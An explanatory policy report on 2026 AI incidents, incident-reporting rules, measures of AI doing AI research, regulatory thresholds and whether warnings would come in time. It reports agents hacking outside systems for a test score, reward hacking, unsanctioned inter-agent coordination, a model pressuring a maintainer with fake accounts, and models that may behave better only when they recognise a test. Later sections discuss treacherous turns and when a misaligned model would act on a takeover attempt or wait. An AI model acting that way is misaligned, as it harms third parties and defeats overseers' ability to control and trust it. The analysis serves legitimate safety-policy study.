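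Bad security explains how the models at OpenAI got out but does little to explain what they did next. OpenAI's investigators read the models' written reasoning and found that some agents noted they were probably attacking a real company without permission and carried on anyway. Agents working on separate tasks left one another messages and divided up the work, although nobody had given them a way to communicate. One agent hesitated to run code at Hugging Face until another told it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation.

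Most of the agents already had the answers they had been sent to find, but they kept attacking for days because they mistakenly believed the test would also check how they had found them. OpenAI attributes this persistence partly to training that had reinforced cheating, a problem called reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in ways its developers did not intend. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to prevent the transfer of private data.

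The agents broke into other people's systems to get a test score, which does not require a desire for freedom. This was still a loss of control, although a less dramatic one than the phrase suggests.

The British test is harder to blame on a faulty environment, because the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, even though it frequently said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more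 often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would hold outside a test.

The frequency of future incidents may settle part of the argument. If the main cause was bad security, incidents should become rare once companies repair their test environments. If the main cause is how developers train the models, incidents should continue as the models get better at finding gaps. The early evidence is mixed. OpenAI announced stricter isolation in August, but by 20 September another of its research models had gained limited internet access. That seems to count against the view that better security is enough, although some of the company's repairs were still unfinished and OpenAI did notice the access this time.

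### Proposals for incident reporting

Both sides can support a duty to report incidents. People who blame weak security want other companies to learn from each failure, as airlines do, and people who fear a loss of control want to know whether failures are becoming more frequent or more serious. The difficulty is deciding what companies must report.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated 13 July, three days before the breach became public. The sponsors had prepared their solution before the problem drew attention, as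 Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. The breach did not create enough of an opening for the bill to become law that year, and in December legislators turned to broader proposals.

The bill would require developers to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, a model that sabotages an order to shut down, or a loss of control. This duty has a serious gap because it applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour.) OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so on a plain reading, the company would not have had to report the incident that the sponsors used to promote the bill.

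California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Most of the categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify.

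A useful reporting rule would cover tests as well as products and include break-ins that did no damage. The Davis-Besse incident did very little damage, yet it was the best available warning of Three Mile Island. The rule would also need to grade incidents by severity, because an agency that received tens of thousands of ungraded reports could easily overlook an important one.

Companies would still have to look for incidents before they could report them, and the events of 2026 gave them mixed reasons to look. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily and published what it found. Google confirmed its May hacks only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. American aviation regulators generally don't penalize pilots who promptly report their own mistakes, whereas the White House has so far offered nothing to companies that report early and only threatened those that report late.

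## Measurements of AI doing AI research, and what governments have done about them

A duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong. AI systems can take over a growing share of a laboratory's research for months without incident, so a government that wants to follow the change needs measurements. Companies and outside researchers published several in the second half of 2026. The measurements cover different things, and progress can look steady or alarming depending on which one is used.

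### Anthropic's 26%

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) put "leads" in quotation marks, and the caution is fair. Anthropic based the figure on its own models' ratings of how far AI had led the work. The figure also depends on what counts as leading. If a person picks the question and Claude plans, runs and writes up the experiments, either could be described as leading.

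The figure is a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up the laboratory's work. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people took as long as before over the other 74%, the laboratory would work 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as Claude's help with the work that people lead, which the 26% excludes.

The amount of code a company writes is an even looser guide to its research speed. Kwa, a researcher at the Berkeley nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, has modelled how Anthropic's growth in code relates to its gain in research speed, though others at METR disagree with the conclusion. One point from the discussion of that model is that if researchers used to spend half their time on things other than code, and every project needs both, even instant coding could only double the number of projects they finish. If a company's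 staff produce many times more code than before, a lot of it probably adds little.

### OpenAI's 46%

OpenAI has tried to measure how often AI completes the research tasks people give it. In November it reported that, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

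OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company produced its earlier figures of this kind. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well have been the messier ones. People had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so agents had more help than the success rate alone suggests.

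The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. It can stay flat even as agents improve if researchers give them harder work, and it overstates their ability if researchers keep the hard parts for themselves.

The September figures on volume are easier to collect but harder to interpret. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 days for every day that a member of OpenAI's research staff worked, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science. OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which could explain some of the increase in experiments.

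OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Gear Live (2026) observed that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Research requires judgement about which experiments are worth running, as well as the ability to code them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) call this judgement research taste and measured part of it on eight new problems in AI research. The AI system under test described experiments in words and interpreted the results. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code in every test, so a model could not score well just by being a better programmer.

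Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one H100, a common AI chip, and 120 hours in total. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to attempt the same problems under the same limits and with the same AI programmer. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard. The main score is a ratio:

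*compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a result ÷ computing time the model needed to reach the same result*

If the expert took 40 hours and the model matched that result in 20, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely reach the same result, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the weaker attempt's final result, counting the full 40 hours for that attempt. This exaggerates the gap if the weaker attempt stopped improving early.

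Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, at about one thirtieth of the experts' cost. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The same experiment also showed a much slower trend. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the quality of the final results, the models' scores had doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. Both trends are real, because models had become much quicker at reaching a good result without improving their final results at the same rate. A minister who saw only one of the two charts would get a very different impression depending on which one it was.

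Forecasts can magnify that difference. Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing model of AI progress, a step they call naive. This raised the model's probability that better research taste alone would set off runaway improvement from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

TasteVal gave models problems that had already been chosen for them, with quick feedback and answers that were easy to check. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested something closer to open-ended research by giving six models seven recent papers on language processing and asking them to propose and rank small follow-up experiments. Another system then attempted all 415 experiments. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. The models' top-ranked experiments did better than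 randomly picked ones, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the experiments the models had written down first.

### METR's task lengths

METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, have a model attempt the same ones, and fit a curve to the results:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of almost 12 hours, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 70 minutes. Those two points imply that it would complete about two thirds of four-hour tasks.

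METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon to be "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's latest update as of 20 November, adds in its title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are expensive to make because each one takes days of paid work by skilled people. A legal threshold set on this scale could become useless just as models approached it.

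METR's results are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Mythos Preview completed at least about half of METR's 16-hour tasks in the spring, while OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The companies, models and tasks all differ. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, whereas a researcher's request often depends on things that only colleagues know. An official who heard only that AI could do "16-hour tasks" would overestimate how much of a laboratory's work it could take over.

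### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

The most direct evidence on research speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment. A small METR team spent 11 weeks at the company, ending on 29 October, and did about as much work as two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

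METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this estimate on an index combining many test scores, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

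METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the estimate is right, the 26% figure greatly understates AI's contribution.

Before this study, outsiders had to rely partly on staff's own estimates of how much faster they worked. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) objected that the company's staff survey was too small and too crude to support its conclusion, and that people are bad at estimating their own speedup. In METR's own 2025 trial, for example, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

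Anthropic's safety policy has its own trigger threshold, called "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when its capabilities are improving, or expected to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic had already reached this threshold.

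Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below the threshold, at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

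Companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the recent changes to the company's policy.

### What Britain's prime minister relied on

The clearest government response to these measurements came on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered questions from the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. Burnham warned that AI was approaching a tipping point where it could improve itself without human direction. Liam Byrne, the MP who had asked about it, published the transcript (Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), which shows what evidence Burnham used.

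Burnham read out two passages from a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had written the day before. In the first, the institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development", but that it was highly uncertain how far this would go. In the second, it wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

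*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter also cited Anthropic's 26% and an OpenAI estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. A public body that could judge measurements of research automation had therefore passed them to a head of government.

Burnham had also spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he told the committee that even people in the laboratories were becoming worried. He cited an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, apparently carried out with the help of AI tools. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

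The attack cannot explain Burnham's warning about self-improvement, because criminals' use of AI tools is not evidence about how AI research is done. He had also promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The attack probably made the warning easier to believe, but the government responded to the two quite differently. After the attack, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) an urgent investigation, a review of every department's cyber defences, and an amendment to a bill that already contained fines and a 24-hour reporting rule. The warning about research automation led to a new Cabinet committee and a diplomatic proposal.

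The proposed "Manchester Compact" among G20 members has four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of these principles contains a number or a provision for what would happen if AI took over most of a laboratory's research. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI law. On the ladder of restraint, this is an inquiry that may be followed by a voluntary commitment.

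On 27 November Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the passages it had removed from METR's report. White, who runs the company's British and Irish business, refused a week later, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

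American officials have done less. No public order, subpoena or agreement appears to cite a measurement of research automation. The June executive order relies on tests of hacking ability, and the White House Accord is mainly about models that break into computer systems. The plainest American statement on the subject came from Anthropic, which wrote in a document it filed before selling shares that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra reports. No AI law had required this warning, but laws protecting shareholders require companies that sell shares to tell investors about serious risks.

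### The triggers written into laws and bills

Most AI laws use the computing power that went into a model as their trigger:

| Law | Operative term | Does it name research automation? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Training computation "greater than 10²⁵" floating-point operations | Not in the trigger; the preamble mentions the risk of models "training other models" |
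| California's SB 53, 2025 | "computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations" | No, but it covers risks from "internal use" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | "greater than 10²⁶ computational operations" | Not in the trigger; developers had to test whether a model could help create another dangerous one |

The duties that follow are mostly to test models, manage risks and report. California imposes its heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Amendments later brought New York's law closer to California's.

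Legislators had good reasons to choose computing power as a trigger for regulation. A developer can estimate it before training starts, an inspector can check it against chips and electricity bills, and it doesn't require an agreed definition of intelligence. But research automation weakens this trigger. If automated research makes training twice as efficient, a model that used to need 10²⁶ operations needs only half as many. After three such improvements it needs 1.25 × 10²⁵, well below the American thresholds and only just above the European one.

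California's law comes closest to providing a way to report the missing figures. The largest developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Automated research is internal use, so developers could include it in these summaries, but the law does not require them to report what share of the work AI does or how fast progress has become.

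Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but that requirement would not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

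The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, seems to come nearest to addressing research automation. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials would not have to measure AI's share of the research to apply such a limit, because it depends on the result of that research. The same week, Amodei proposed a similar speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly improves AI. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and a laboratory working at twice the old pace would make three years' worth of progress in that time.

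### Why research automation makes a difficult trigger

The companies hold nearly all the data. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access, kept the right to remove confidential material, and then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal but could not publish the missing evidence. Government bodies have no more secure access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that neither company would give Britain's AI Security Institute new models to test.

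A law would also have to define its threshold. "AI does half of the research" could mean that AI leads half of the work, succeeds at half of the tasks people give it, or accounts for half of the gain in speed. A laboratory could meet the threshold under one definition but not another.

However the threshold is defined, companies would have a reason to stay just below it. A manager could approve each of Claude's plans and record the work as led by a person, without changing how anyone works. Companies could also choose tests that give lower results. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it added other developers' models.

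Even with an honest, agreed figure, ministers would have no particular victim to protect. The Treasury had banks to protect after the Mythos announcement, and Burnham had a government department to defend after November's attack. An index rising at 1.9 times its old rate gives nobody a specific loss to complain to ministers about, while a company facing a limit knows exactly what it would lose.

Mandatory reporting would deal with part of this. OpenAI itself argues that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. The main objection is that the figures could help rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for the redactions. A regulator could receive the sensitive figures in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

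Outside evaluators could check what the companies report by taking their own measurements. This need not be expensive, since METR's study took about two and a half people 11 weeks, and at that rate 15 people could study six companies at once. The obstacles are access and independence, as they are for the auditors under the White House Accord, so a law would have to give outside evaluators the right to inspect.

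The most ambitious remedy is a duty that starts automatically when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Officials would not have to act against a powerful company on a disputed forecast, which the FAA failed to do with the 737 MAX in 2018. But a limit may just shift the work to other models. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model for security reasons in August, the computing power it gave to that class of model fell by 59.2% within a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI also argues that automated research could make AI safer, so a broad limit would slow useful work too. An exemption for safety research would encourage companies to label more of their work as safety research.

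### A threshold of two, with numbers

An automatic rule also has to allow for measurement error. Suppose a law requires a company to stop training more powerful models whenever its pace of progress, by an outside estimate, is at least twice an agreed baseline. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a typical error of about 16% in either direction.

Now take two invented laboratories. The true pace at Alder is 1.7, so the law should leave it alone. At Birch it is 2.4, so the law should stop it. The evaluators' estimate for Alder comes out at 2.1 and the estimate for Birch at 1.9. Alder has to stop for no good reason, a false alarm, and Birch carries on, a missed alarm. Neither result needs bad luck on a large scale:

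| Threshold in the law | Chance of a false alarm at Alder | Chance of a missed alarm at Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 36% | 4% |
| 2.0 | 15% | 13% |
| 2.2 | 5% | 29% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Measuring more often doesn't solve the problem either. With four independent estimates a year and a threshold of 2.0, Alder has about an even chance of at least one false alarm. The law could require two high estimates in a row, which reduces that chance to about 6%. But Birch could not then trigger the rule for six months. In that time it would make progress that would have taken more than 14 months at the old pace, and there would still be a 24% chance that it had not triggered the rule by the end.

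These figures also overstate how well the rule works, because they assume that errors are random. A badly chosen baseline or a set of tests that suits one company's models would bias every estimate in the same direction, and taking more measurements would not correct the error.

The two errors are not equally harmful, however, and the harm depends on what the law requires. A wrongful inspection wastes a few weeks of people's time, while a wrongful halt could cost a company billions. A legislature could therefore set a low threshold for inspections and a high one for halts. If inspections began at an estimate of 1.8 and training had to stop at 2.2, Alder would have a 36% chance of an unnecessary inspection but only a 5% chance of an unnecessary halt. Birch might still escape a halt at first, but there is a 96% chance that inspectors would already be in its laboratory, with better evidence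 than the index provides.

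## Whether a warning would come in time

A threshold for inspections or halts is useful only if enough time remains to act when a measurement crosses it. If Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold, which METR thinks is plausible, 113 days passed before METR said so publicly.

Some writers on AI risk have argued for years that no warning will be both early enough and clear enough to act on, however carefully people measure AI capabilities. They said this before the incidents of 2026, so those incidents are a partial test of the argument.

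### No fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They gave students a questionnaire in a room that then filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Nobody wanted to look panicky, so each student tried to look calm while checking the others, who also looked calm.

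A fire alarm ends this stalemate because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky could not remember an alarm that had turned out to be a real fire. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, will have no such alarm. There may be many warning signs, but people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

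Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming, and outsiders know less than they do. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. An impressive result may also show only that the task was easier than people thought. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about general intelligence.

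Yudkowsky also distrusted experts who said AGI was far off. At a conference, he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. He cites a survey of 352 researchers whose forecasts depended heavily on wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation within 121 years, while a random subset gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans within 44 years.

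Yudkowsky concluded that people must act without an alarm. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, quotes him as saying that they will otherwise, at best, wait "until it’s too late to help much".

Yudkowsky's prediction about what people would feel able to say has held up poorly. In November 2026 Burnham warned MPs about AI improving itself, and Anthropic warned investors. He did allow that alarm might become respectable "very soon before the end", so a defender could reply that the end is now near, which would be hard to refute in time to matter.

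The prediction that the evidence would stay open to dispute has held up better. AP (2026) reported METR's finding about Anthropic's pace the day it came out, so secrecy about the headline figure cannot explain the weak response. But METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations, who were some of the best-informed people in the world on the subject, were very uncertain.

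### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that an AI system could hide signs that it was dangerous. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines years in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill bystanders. Engineers make the systems smarter and accidents fall, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general AI in a sealed environment, where it behaves better the smarter it gets. The group releases it, with disastrous results.

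In what Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*, an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals, without warning, once it is strong enough to win. *Treacherous Turn*, a short entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, explains why an AI might do this. A weak system gets more by trading with people than by fighting them, and they can shut it down if it alarms them. Above some level of capability, it can take what it wants and resist being switched off.

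The AI need not plan any of this from the start. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it is helpful because that is the only way it can do so. As its abilities grow, it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal better.

Good behaviour cannot count against the argument, because a well-behaved system could be either safe or waiting to misbehave. People therefore cannot use its behaviour to decide how much to worry. They can examine other evidence, as OpenAI's investigators did after the Hugging Face breach when they read the models' written reasoning, but a system capable of hiding its intentions might hide them there too.

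### The narrow range

A third argument, which does not assume deception, is that an AI can serve as a warning only within a limited range of capability. It must be capable enough to do something frightening but not capable enough to succeed if it tries to take control. AI safety researchers have debated whether this range is so narrow that AI will pass through it almost unnoticed.

The time available depends on how wide the range is and how fast AI improves. If the upper limit is four times the lower one on some scale of capability, and capability doubles every three months, AI crosses the range in six months. If the upper limit is only twice the lower one, AI crosses the range in three months, which may be the time between two model releases.

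*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason to expect little warning from less capable AI. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) does not destroy a tenth of the planet, and it may do nothing unmistakably alarming.

Much of the disagreement is about how frightening a warning must be. If it has to change the minds of half the people who now doubt the danger, perhaps only a failed attempt to seize power would be enough, and few systems would be able to make such an attempt and still fail. If it has to persuade only one doubter in ten, an AI that embezzled money or threatened its users might be enough. A much wider range of systems could provide that kind of warning, and several small events could together persuade as many people as one large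 one.

### Replies and the evidence of 2026

People who expect warnings point out that companies run many imperfect systems at once, and every one of them would have to hold off misbehaving for there to be no early warning. The systems' abilities are also uneven, so a model can be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether anyone is watching.

The incidents of 2026 support this reply. Models could break into other companies' systems but were nowhere near taking control of anything. Anthropic's earliest known case dates from January, and in September an OpenAI research model gained internet access it should not have had. AI was therefore in this range of capability for at least eight months, which is enough to reject the narrowest version of the argument. The incidents provide little evidence about the stricter version, in which only an attempted takeover would convince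 most doubters, because no such attempt occurred.

These incidents also only partly support the hope that people will catch clumsy attempts. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure noticed nothing.

Another reply is that developers replace models so often that a model with unwanted goals would do better to act early than to wait. Suppose an attempt to take control would succeed 5% of the time today and 80% of the time in a year. If the model has a 50% chance of keeping its goals until then, waiting gives it a 40% chance of success, so it waits. If retraining leaves it only a 5% chance of keeping its goals, waiting gives it a 4% chance of success, so it does slightly better by acting now. This early attempt would nearly always fail, and the failure would warn people.

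Bostrom anticipated a weakness in this reply. A model may not mind being replaced if it expects its successor to have similar goals, and it might even malfunction in a way that leads engineers to trust the next version too much. The incidents of 2026 do not help settle this, because OpenAI's agents were pursuing a test score and nobody has reported that fear of replacement made them hurry.

Incidents would also give no warning of a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop, because the system causes no incidents while it waits. The British tests of Claude models show how hard it would be to detect such a system. The newer models may have become safer, or they may only have become better at recognising a test. Bostrom's story of falling accident rates is consistent with either explanation.

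Fixing the failures that people catch could make a timely warning less likely. Developers train models not to repeat misconduct that was detected, which removes the models that misbehave in obvious ways. If any models were waiting to misbehave until they were unlikely to be caught, this training would not remove them. A fall in reported incidents during 2027 could therefore mean that security had improved, that training had improved, or that the remaining failures were harder to detect.

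### The point of no return

A clear warning can still come too late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, defines the *point of no return* as the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. This point may come well before AI systems are visibly in charge. Since people could lose control gradually, they might pass it without knowing.

A warning is useful only if

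*time from the warning to the point of no return > response lag*

The response lag here must be measured until there is a restraint strong enough to prevent the harm. The White House Accord came 70 days after the Hugging Face breach was disclosed, but it was a set of voluntary promises. By December, the United States had still not imposed a binding duty.

People also have to notice the event before they can respond. An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal 98 days before the public heard of it. If an event happened a year before the point of no return and took three months to come to light, nine months would remain. That would be enough time for another accord, or for a treaty negotiated as quickly as those after Chernobyl, but not for an ordinary law. Congress took about 26 months to legislate after the Grand Canyon collision, and about as long after the Lion Air crash.

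Nobody knows whether or when there will be a point of no return, so governments can't apply this test directly. But they can estimate how much AI changes while they are responding.

### How much changes during the lag

If a capability doubles every *d* months, then over a lag of *t* months it grows by a factor of

*2^(t/d)*

TasteVal's compute multiplier had recently doubled about every three months. At that rate, a capability grows by a factor of 1.7 in 70 days, 3.2 in the five months from Chernobyl to the two conventions, and 256 in the two years a law typically takes. Over the 26-month lag for the two aviation laws, it grows by a factor of about 400.

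The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's time horizon grows somewhat more slowly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo revised his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland revised his to 4.5. The quality of models' final results in TasteVal doubled only every 14.6 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 70 days | Growth in 5 months | Growth in 2 years |
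|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 3.2 times | 256 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.4 times | 64 times |
| 5.5 months | 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 21 times |
| 14.6 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |

The choice of measure hardly matters for a quick response, but for a law it could make the factor in the last column either 3 or 256.

These figures assume a steady doubling time, which an intelligence explosion would not have. Suppose the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. Growth would then be 3.7-fold over five months, compared with 3.2-fold at a steady rate, and 75-fold over ten months, compared with 10-fold. At twelve months the formula gives infinity, so some limit missing from the model must stop the growth before then. Acceleration therefore adds much more growth when the response is slow than when it is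 fast.

A model that used computing 256 times as efficiently would not be 256 times as likely to harm anyone, though. TasteVal's best model matched an expert's result with 2.3 times less computing. If that advantage grew 256-fold, the model would need about four minutes of computing to match what took the expert 40 hours. Many experiments cannot run that fast, so the trend would also have to slow.

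The danger depends more on whether a system has a specific ability, such as escaping from a test environment unnoticed, and on how good the defences are than on how much its capability grows. A model just short of that ability might gain it with 1.7 times the capability, while another might grow 256 times on a scale unrelated to escaping and still not gain it. Defenders can also use better AI, so some of the growth helps them.

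### How fast an intelligence explosion could run

AI timeline forecasts shortened sharply in November 2026, mostly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. By their rough definition, this is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

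Their starting point is that AI now makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is close to what simple arithmetic gives. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution brings the rate to about 1.7. They then used several methods to project when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Projected date |
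|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help to researchers per point of model capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

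The last method gives the earliest date partly because it includes feedback, in which better AI speeds up the work on still better AI. Most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, is more accurate, the same arithmetic puts AI's contribution at about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Lorica also points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

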